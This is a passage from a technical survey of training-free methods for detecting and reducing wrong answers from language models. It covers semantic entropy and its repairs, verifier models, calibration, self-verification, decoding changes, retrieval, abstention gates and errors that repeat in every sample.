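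Token probabilities do not solve the problem by themselves, because step 4 divides them by the total probability of the sampled answers. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about whose coronation William Walton wrote a march for. In one scenario, the sampled answers "George VI", "Queen Elizabeth II", "Queen Elizabeth" and "Edward VIII" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. In the other, each probability is half as large, so 60% of the model's probability lies on answers that were never sampled. After the division, both scenarios have the same probabilities and therefore the same semantic entropy, 1.55 bits (the paper's table gives 2, which does not follow from its formula).

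Their repair keeps the missing probability and divides it equally among the meanings found in the samples and a category for everything else. It also treats "Queen Elizabeth" as a vaguer answer than "Queen Elizabeth II", not a competing one. The entropies become 1.83 and 2.20 bits.

The missing probability can reveal an error even when the samples agree. When asked who created the fictional Sergeant Cuff, a Falcon model answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins. Its semantic entropy was 0, but the sampled answers accounted for only 80% of the probability, and the repaired score was 0.47. On a question about albedo that the model got right, semantic entropy was also 0, but the repaired score was lower, at 0.28.

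Across 40 combinations of models and question sets, the repaired score beat each of seven alternatives in significantly more than half of them, though often by small margins. With a Llama 2 model on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.832. The repair requires token probabilities. It also works only for short answers, because any particular long answer has such a low probability that nearly everything would count as missing.

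### When the grouping is wrong

All these versions depend on sorting the answers correctly. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their entailment model's decisions by hand, and it was right 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on the other. Splitting answers that mean the same thing makes the entropy too high. In the *Nature* study, a model sometimes replied that a television service had launched in 1998 and sometimes that it had launched on 1 October 1998. The two answers did not entail each other, so the method flagged a correct answer. Merging answers that differ makes the entropy too low. OATML describes the system treating "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to what encephalitis inflames.

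Grouping also assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Entailment models' judgments do not always follow this rule, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. This hardly matters for short answers. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues found only about three inconsistent pairs per 100 TriviaQA questions with a Llama 2 model.

Longer or more uneven answers are harder to group by meaning. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first merge identical answers, then answers with very similar numerical representations, and use the entailment model only for the rest. Finally, they reconsider the borderline pairs. They also ask each question in three paraphrases. The table gives AUROC values for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B.

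| Version | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, Qwen | SQuAD with passage, Llama | SQuAD with passage, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.828 | 0.817 | 0.614 | 0.533 |
| With paraphrases only | 0.840 | 0.829 | 0.547 | 0.575 |
| With better grouping only | 0.870 | 0.833 | 0.730 | 0.706 |
| With both | 0.871 | 0.887 | 0.711 | 0.705 |

Better grouping improved results in all four columns. Paraphrases alone improved them slightly in three and worsened them in the fourth. When the model had a passage to read, ordinary semantic entropy was not far above chance, and most of the improvement came from better grouping.

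The choice of entailment model affects the groups, so scores from different papers are not strictly comparable. Li and colleagues, for instance, had to replace the usual entailment model with one that ran on their system. Even with perfect grouping, a question with several right answers can produce high entropy without any mistake.

### One table of scores, many summaries

Semantic entropy turns each entailment judgement into a yes or a no. Other methods keep the entailment model's probabilities. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, point out that the text-only methods all have a common form. With m sampled answers, the entailment model fills in a matrix P with m rows and m columns, where

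P_jk = the degree to which answer j entails answer k

on a scale from 0 to 1. Each method then reduces the matrix to a single number.

The simplest way to reduce the matrix to one number is the mean pairwise distance, which is 1 minus the average of all the entries. In the Sydney example, suppose the entailment model gives 1 to each pair of answers with the same year and 0 to every other pair. Then 6² + 3² + 1² = 46 of the 100 entries are 1, so the distance is 0.54. If all ten answers agree, the distance is 0.

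Another reduction produces a fractional count of meanings. It treats the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between answers that entail each other, and computes

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λ_i)

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how its points connect. In the example, each of the three groups contributes an eigenvalue of 0 and the other seven eigenvalues are 1, so U is 3. When the entailment model is unsure whether two groups differ, U takes a value between whole numbers, so nobody has to choose a cut-off for "same meaning".

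A third method, eccentricity, uses the Laplacian's eigenvectors to give each answer coordinates, then measures how scattered the answers are. Kernel language entropy turns the matrix into a measure of similarity and computes its entropy, so two nearly equivalent answers add less to the score than two unrelated ones. McCabe and colleagues ranked the methods by how well they detected wrong answers. Kernel language entropy, the fractional count U and their own estimate of the number of meanings shared the top ranks, all above semantic entropy.

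### How much better could such a score be?

Xue and colleagues estimated how well any method that reduces the matrix to a score could detect hallucinations. They trained a graph neural network, a program that learns from items and the links between them, to predict from the matrix whether an answer was a hallucination. GPT-4 labeled the answers by comparing them with the reference. Such a network can learn many different rules for turning a matrix into a score, so its AUROC on new examples gives a rough ceiling for methods that work without labels.

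The experiment used Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral, with questions from SQuAD and TriviaQA. In all six settings, the best existing method came very close to the network's performance. But the best method varied by setting, so a user would need some labelled questions to choose one.

The result suggests that more sophisticated calculations on the same matrix will not help much. This is an estimate, because a different network or more training examples might have found a better rule. The result also doesn't apply to methods that use other information, such as the token probabilities in Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues' repair or the paraphrases in Tong and colleagues' method.

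### Comparing answers with a second model's

Xue and colleagues found more room for improvement by adding another model, which they call the verifier. It answers the same question ten times, and the entailment model compares each of its answers with each of the first model's, filling a second matrix. If the verifier were always right, the average of this matrix would be the probability that the first model's answers are right. Real verifiers make mistakes, but the average should still track accuracy to some degree.

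They trained the graph network again with both matrices, and the ceiling rose clearly. It rose even when the verifier was weaker than the model under test. A weighted average of the two mean distances,

(1 − w) × distance within the first model + w × distance between the models

came close to the new ceiling with a suitable weight w.

Running a second model can add a lot of computation, about ten times the original amount when a verifier with 70 billion parameters checks a model with 7 billion. To reduce this, Xue and colleagues propose a two-stage check. The system accepts an answer if the first model's samples agree closely and flags it if they disagree strongly. It sends only the cases in between to the verifier and decides them using another threshold on the distance between the two models.

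They tested this on 20 pairs of models and three sets of questions. The next table shows the average results with Llama 3 70B as the verifier.

| Questions | Largest gain in AUROC | Share sent to verifier for 70% of the gain | Share sent for 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 49% | 87% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43% | 79% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 40% | 72% |

A gain of 0.07 to 0.10 is large for this field, where many repairs add 0.01 or 0.02. The savings in computation are more modest, because keeping 95% of the gain still requires sending most questions to the verifier. With the 7- and 70-billion-parameter pair, that adds seven to nine times the original computation. A smaller verifier needs less, and Mixtral gave particularly good results for the computation it used.

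The thresholds come from 400 questions with known answers, so the method needs some labelled data even though it trains neither language model. Thresholds chosen on one set of questions worked nearly as well on others from the same dataset. Xue and colleagues proved a limit on how far the AUROC can fall from one set to the other, but it is loose. With 20 candidate values for each threshold and 100 hallucinations among the labelled answers, it allows a drop of 0.49. It limits only the AUROC, not the error rate among answered questions.

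A more basic weakness of the two-stage design is that it skips the verifier when the first model's samples agree, so it would accept an error that the model repeats in every sample. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) suggests that consulting a second model is useful in such cases. In tests with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, among the 5% of answers on which a model was most confident, the wrong answers showed significantly more disagreement between models than the right ones.

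Checking every confident answer would take less computation if the second model did not have to write its own answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes giving it the first model's answer and measuring how improbable the words are under the second model. This requires token probabilities only from the second model, so a user could check a closed commercial model with an open one. Whether the second model writes its own answer or scores the first model's, the comparison fails when both models make the same mistake.

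## What other methods reduce wrong answers without retraining?

Comparing sampled answers is one of several ways to deal with wrong answers without changing a model's weights. Some of the others also detect errors, by estimating how likely an answer is to be right, but someone still has to choose a threshold for that estimate. The rest try to prevent errors by changing how the model picks words, what it reads before answering, or when it declines to answer. These methods usually don't show which answers are still wrong.

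### The probability of the answer

The simplest score is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested whether this probability matches accuracy. They used UnifiedQA, a question-answering version of Google's T5 model, and computed

confidence = P(chosen answer) / Σ P(candidate answer)

where the sum runs over all the candidate answers to a question.

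Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To compute it, we group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. On a hard set of multiple-choice questions, UnifiedQA was right 44% of the time and had an ECE of 0.22. It was often almost certain of a wrong answer. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, for example, it put nearly all its probability on respiration and almost none on photosynthesis.

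Jiang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to separate right candidates from wrong ones, which lowered the ECE to 0.14. They then applied temperature scaling, which does not change the weights, and the ECE fell to 0.075. Temperature scaling raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/τ and divides each result by their total. With τ = 2, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The same candidate still has the highest probability, so accuracy does not change.

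The value of τ must be learned from questions with known answers, and it may not suit other questions. Jiang and colleagues learned a value of 1.35 on one group of datasets, but the best value for their main test questions was 1.13, so the scaling had flattened the probabilities too much. Rescaling also does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. When every question has two candidates, it doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same.

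For free-text answers, the score also depends on the wording. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the model gave "devoted" a probability of 0.04 and "dedicated" 0.94, although the two words meant the same thing in context.

The usefulness of token probabilities also depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the probability of answers from five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after different prompts. The average AUROC was 0.57, not far above chance, when the prompt contained only the question, and 0.76 with the prompt that had originally produced the answer. A user who scores answers later with a shorter prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that token probabilities are nearly useless. Even with the original prompt, the models were overconfident in all 20 combinations of model and question set.

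Training after the initial text-prediction stage may cause some of this overconfidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The researchers argue that a model that is 70% confident but only 60% accurate could predict text better by lowering its confidence, so training tends to remove the gap. This works only if the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing, which it can't do when it reasons step by step. In their tests, models that reasoned this way were not well calibrated, and neither were models given instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, as most chatbots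 are.

Abstaining can discard many right answers even when a model is well calibrated. Yona and colleagues based their simulation of this loss on one of Nakkiran and colleagues' well-calibrated base models.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A user can also ask the model to judge its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The score, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "(A)".

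The largest model tested had 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, its P(True), the probability it assigned to an answer being correct, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples made it much better calibrated but improved its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on questions with short answers. Models judged answers from smaller models more accurately than their own, possibly because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

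On the very small models in Cherif's test, this kind of self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.69, slightly better than agreement between samples. In the larger *Nature* study, it did clearly worse than semantic entropy.

The model can also state its confidence as a number, which requires no access to token probabilities. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues put 200 four-choice questions to 15 commercial models and asked for an answer and a probability. Some questions needed careful calculation or exact recall of a text, and others had answers that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average of

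(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% can expect a score of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

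The Brier score improves with accuracy as well as with good self-assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.173 by stating 100% confidence every time. That score is still better than the random guesser's, even though the stated confidence would carry no information.

On much harder problems, a strong model's stated confidence can be far too high but still useful for ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, with a probability for each. They removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The average stated probability was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine. The AUROC was 0.71. The model solved 4 of the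 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, and forecasting success on a problem is a different task from judging a finished answer.

Kim and Kang also inserted an answer into the model's reply and had the model write only the probability that it was correct. The stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it tended to be higher for the model's own wrong answers. For answers that the models had produced themselves, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. This lies between the two figures for token probability, so which method appears better can depend on the prompt used to measure token probability.

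### Having the model check and revise its answer

The methods so far only score an answer. Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tries to correct it. One model does all the work:

1. It drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
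4. It rewrites the draft to fit the new answers.

For example, a model's draft list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, the model answered Chicago, and it left her out of the final list.

The method relies on models recalling a fact more accurately when asked about it separately than when writing a long answer. When Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right. It answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names correctly.

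If the prompt in step 3 includes the draft, the model tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. Dhuliawala and colleagues got better results by asking the questions in a new prompt without the draft. Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions, perhaps because models tend to confirm whatever a yes/no question suggests.

In the list task, the best version raised the share of correct names from 17% to 36%. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. In biographies, the share of facts that an automatic fact-checker judged to be supported rose from 56% to 71%, while the total number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Supported facts therefore fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8, and unsupported ones from roughly 7.3 to 3.5. Much of the improvement came from deleting doubtful claims.

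The best version for biographies answers each question separately and then compares each answer with the draft, so ten questions require about 23 model calls. The results come from one old model. The check also misses any mistake that the model repeats when asked directly.

### When self-correction fails

A simpler approach is to show the model its own answer and ask it to find and fix any mistakes. Early studies reported large gains from this, but some had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which prevented the model from changing answers that were already right. When *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) tested models without this help, accuracy fell for every model on every benchmark. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, found no earlier work in which a model successfully corrected itself on general tasks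 using only feedback it had been prompted to generate. Self-correction worked well with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running a program.

The main difficulty in self-correction seems to be finding the error. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites evidence that models can fix a mistake once someone points it out, but can't locate it themselves. Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one.

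Newer results are more favourable but depend on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to revise their answers without outside feedback. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all questions. SAT is a type of logic puzzle in which every condition must hold, BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions. The BBEH and HLE results are for multiple-choice questions.

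| Model and test | Right before | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |

A model can easily check a proposed solution to a SAT puzzle by going through the conditions one by one. On these puzzles, no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Revision did much more damage on tasks where checking is harder. Out of every 100 BBEH questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 first got 35 right, then changed 13.3 of those (38%) to wrong answers, and it ended up with a slightly lower score than it started with. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, but a user would still see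 a right answer replaced by a wrong one.

Factual questions are more like the harder cases, since a model can't verify a date by thinking about it for longer. Chain-of-Verification partly avoids this problem by asking the model a new question without showing it the old answer, which is more like drawing another sample than rereading the draft. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found gains both with and without external sources, but the gains were steadier with them.

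### Changing how the model picks tokens

Decoding methods try to prevent errors while the model is writing. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's scores determine the next token. It is also possible to compute scores from an earlier layer. Decoding by Contrasting Layers, or DoLa, compares the two, on the theory that factual knowledge shows up in the later layers. As *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) describes it, the method picks the early layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's and subtracts its scores:

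new score = log p(token, last layer) − log p(token, early layer)

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is". An early layer gives Sydney a probability of 0.40 and Canberra 0.05, and the last layer gives them 0.45 and 0.40. Greedy decoding would pick Sydney. DoLa scores each word by the log of the ratio of its last-layer probability to its early-layer probability. Sydney scores ln(0.45/0.40) = 0.12 and Canberra scores ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.08, so DoLa picks Canberra.

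The subtraction can also give nonsense tokens high scores. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 would score 2.30, higher than Canberra, so the method has to exclude tokens that are very unlikely in the last layer. A more serious weakness is that the probability of a common misconception can also rise in the later layers. If the last layer assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, the contrast may increase it further.

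Context-aware decoding uses the same idea for questions about a supplied document. It computes the next token's probability with and without the document and strengthens the difference:

new score = (1 + α) log p(with document) − α log p(without document)

Suppose a contract sets a notice period of 30 days, but 60 days is more common in the training data. Without the contract in the prompt, the model gives 30 days a probability of 0.10 and 60 days 0.90. With the contract, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, so the model is still more likely to give the wrong period. With α = 1, converting the new scores back into probabilities gives 0.86 for 30 days and 0.14 for 60 days.

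This makes the answer more faithful to the document but not necessarily more factual, because the method strengthens the document's mistakes too. It also runs the model twice for every token. Cherif notes that such decoding changes can make the text less fluent or less varied. Both methods need scores for the whole vocabulary at every step, and DoLa needs access to the model's internal layers as well, so customers of most closed models cannot use them.

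### Shifting internal activations

Activation steering changes the numbers inside the network while it runs. A developer collects true and false statements, feeds them to the model, and records its internal states (activations) at some layer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction,

v = average activation for true statements − average activation for false statements

and the program adds a multiple of it while the model writes an answer:

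new activation = old activation + αv

Steering counts as training-free here because it leaves the weights unchanged, but it needs labelled statements and a choice of layer and strength α. If α is too small, steering has little effect, and if α is too large, it can disrupt the text.

Steering depends on a direction learned from one set of statements also representing truth in other statements. A related method uses probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal states whether a statement is true. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which probes generalised poorly, and they argue that internal states often lack the information needed to recognise an error. If they are right, steering could not supply that information.

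An experiment by Kadavath and colleagues gives an idea of the size of the problem, although it involved fine-tuning. They trained a model on trivia to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.61 on story completion and 0.62 on mathematical word problems. When they added other tasks to the training, including story completion, the AUROC for stories rose to 0.85.

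### Giving the model documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. This is the only preventive method here that gives the model facts it never learned, such as yesterday's exchange rate. A user can also detect errors by retrieving documents afterwards and checking the answer against them.

Retrieval is most valuable for rare facts. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' biography test, the search-based system PerplexityAI scored 62% overall, compared with 71% for Chain-of-Verification, but it did better on the rarest facts. The systems used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Still, a gain on rare facts is expected, since a model can't verify a fact it never learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented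 Generation* (2026) notes that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers when it has no external data. The method's checking questions can be sent to a search system instead of the model.

Documents can also distract a model. Jiang and colleagues added the opening sentences of a retrieved Wikipedia article to each prompt without checking that the article contained the answer. Accuracy on their main multiple-choice test fell from 77% to 74%, although calibration improved slightly.

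A model can still give wrong answers when the right source is in the prompt. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini ten questions, each with two sources that contradicted each other. It answered all ten, picking one side each time. On ten other questions, the documents were on topic but didn't contain the answer, and it answered three anyway. Hintsanen counts any answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained, even if the answer was true. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, but a system that searches still has to decide when it can answer without searching and which source to rely on. Yona and colleagues argue that this again requires a model to recognise its own uncertainty. Deliberately falsified documents are a separate problem.

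### Telling the model to abstain

The simplest method is to tell the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient. This can be very effective, but how well it works depends on the model and the wording. Epoch AI's tests on SimpleQA showed that a prompt that encourages guessing can almost eliminate refusals.

Hintsanen compared such an instruction with an outside gate, a program that blocks answers with too little support. The gate computes

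S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

where A is the agreement among three sampled answers, P is how much the answer stays the same when the question is rephrased, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. If S is above 0.55, the gate withholds the answer.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. Each row covers ten questions, so each question counts for 10%. The first row gives the share of answerable questions on which the system wrongly abstained. The other rows give the share of questions it answered when it should have abstained.

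| Situation | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is in the text | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Sources conflict | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Text is on topic but lacks the answer | 30% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Prompt demands a confident answer | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The instruction did better than the gate in every situation except the first. The gate failed on conflicting sources because the model consistently answered from one source. Typical low values for these answers were A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26, which give S = 0.54, just under the threshold. The gate measures stability and shared words, and an answer copied from the wrong source has both.

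Combining the two did not change the overall results for GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o. For GPT-3.5, which follows instructions less reliably, it reduced unwanted answers from 6% to 4%, or from three questions to two. The advantage was larger in a second test, with 100 questions and no supporting text. GPT-3.5 abstained on 62 when told to and on all 100 with the gate. But this test counted every answer as a failure, including correct ones. With no text, C is always 0, so the gate blocks many answers whether or not they are true. The test shows that a gate can make a model abstain when it doesn't follow instructions, but not that the gate blocks the right answers.

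Newer models follow instructions better, but they may not be better at abstaining when they should. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning increased hallucinations or made models worse at abstaining. They suggest asking models to hedge instead of abstaining, so that users still get correct answers in which the model has low confidence. A hedge is useful only if it reflects the model's actual uncertainty about that answer, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that current models are poor at this.

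### What each method requires

A user who cannot see a closed model's token probabilities can score its text with an open model instead. But this measures the open model's uncertainty, as Pesaranghader and Li (2026) point out in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*. Every detector in the table also needs some questions with known answers if the user wants to choose a threshold from data.

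| Method | Purpose | Access needed | Extra computation | Labels needed to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Detects | Token probabilities | Almost none | None; some for rescaling |
| P(True) | Detects | Token probabilities | One short call | None, but a few examples help |
| Stated confidence | Detects | Text only | A few more tokens | None |
| Chain-of-Verification | Corrects | Text only | Several calls, often over ten | None, but a few worked examples help |
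| Contrasting layers (DoLa) | Prevents | Internal layers | Small | None; some for tuning |
| Context-aware decoding | Prevents | Scores for all tokens | About double | None; some for choosing α |
| Activation steering | Prevents | Internal states, with the ability to change them | Very small once set up | True and false statements |
| Retrieval | Prevents or detects | Text only, plus a document collection | A search and a longer prompt | None |
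| Instruction to abstain | Prevents | Text only | Almost none | None |
| Outside gate | Detects and blocks | Text only | At least three more answers | None; some for the threshold |

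## Which wrong answers do consistency checks miss?

In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked a language model whether 3691 is prime. The model answered that it isn't, because it is divisible by 7 and 13. In three more samples, the model again answered that 3691 isn't prime, though in one of them it gave the divisors as 7 and 19. All four answers are wrong, because 3691 is prime.

Zhang and colleagues score an answer by comparing it with each sample, counting 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and taking the average. The verdict is "not prime" in every sample here, so this wrong answer gets 0, the best possible score. The semantic entropy is also 0.

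Rewording the question slightly revealed the error. The same model answered yes to "Is the number 3691 prime?" and to "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" The paper's method therefore asks the question in several wordings and also consults a second model. On two sets of open-ended questions, it raised the AUROC by 0.14 and 0.07 over a check that only repeats the original question. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on 500 questions about prime numbers, but the right answer to all of them was yes, so a method that favoured yes would also have done well.

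Consistency checks can also flag correct answers. ChatGPT correctly answered a question about US senators at a temperature of 0 but gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature, so a check would have flagged the correct one. A false alarm like this deprives the user of a correct answer, but a repeated error is worse because it passes the check and reaches the user.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

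*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how common repeated errors are. It calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning as the greedy answer. If any sample differs in meaning, it calls the error inconsistent.

These labels depend on the sampling settings. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.1 to the only alternative. At a temperature of 1, the chance that all 15 samples repeat the wrong answer is 0.9^15, or 0.21. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.988, and the chance of 15 repeats rises to 0.83.

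Tan and colleagues counted both types of error in nine Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. This trend may not hold for today's leading models, since all nine models date from 2024.

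They then tested detectors on each type of error separately, with the same number of wrong answers in each test. The table gives AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

| Method | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

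Semantic entropy was the best of the three training-free methods on varying errors and the worst on repeated ones. Its AUROC on repeated errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and both question sets.

This failure follows almost directly from the definition of AUROC. If every wrong answer has an entropy of 0, none can rank as more suspect than a right answer. A wrong answer can only tie with the right answers that also have an entropy of 0, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. If 92% of the right answers have an entropy of 0, for example, the AUROC is 0.46.

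Answer probabilities and the model's own ratings also didn't work well on repeated errors, because the model too rarely gave these answers low probabilities or rated them as probably false. Even a probe trained on labelled answers did clearly worse on repeated errors, so the model's internal states also contain less evidence of them.

### Adding a second model's internal states

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to add a probe on a second model, which reads the question and the first model's answer. The final score combines the two probes:

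score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

The weight λ is chosen using questions with known answers. The second model reads the answer only once, whereas a two-model consistency check needs ten or more extra answers. Neither language model needs retraining, but the probes need labelled answers.

The second probe improved detection of repeated errors for all four models. It also helped when the training and test questions came from different datasets, which is closer to real use. In that setting, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

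The method may also work for closed models. On repeated errors by Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone had an AUROC of 0.87, higher than the 0.83 of a probe on Qwen's own states. Combining the two raised the AUROC only to 0.88. A user could therefore run a closed model's answers through an open model, probe the open model's states, and lose little by not seeing the closed model's own.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

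Tan and colleagues found little overlap between different models' repeated errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

Other studies found much more agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one.

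The 9.6% and the 87% measure different things. Tan and colleagues' figure is a share of all the questions on which the first model repeats an error, including those the second model gets right. The Colombian figure covers only models that answered wrongly, and they had few wrong options to choose from. Suppose a second model is wrong on 20% of the questions where the first model repeats an error, and gives the same wrong answer in half of those cases. The overlap is then 10% of all the first model's repeated errors, but 50% of those where both models are wrong.

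The choice of second model also matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions with three wrong options each. When both models were wrong, they would pick the same option a third of the time by chance, but two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so checking answers against a second model may become less useful as models improve.

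Using a different company's model doesn't remove the problem entirely. An exploratory test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT models and two of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

### Certain errors about known facts

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer to a question that it normally answers correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found such errors in three steps:

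1. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy answer and five samples.
2. They put a short introduction before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students are taking a hard test, and the text includes a few deliberate spelling mistakes.
3. They kept the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its certainty in the wrong answer.

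The study measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. It tested models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

Simhi and colleagues reported that the introductions caused models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to miss 2% to 20% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. The researchers then found the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model and the measure, 10% to 40% of the wrong answers were above it.

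Certainty was a worse guide for models tuned to follow instructions. The base Mistral model assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about 20% of its wrong answers, while the instruction-tuned version assigned at least 0.9 to about the same share. One tuned model assigned a probability of 0.98 to its answer that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen gas, when it actually gives off hydrogen chloride.

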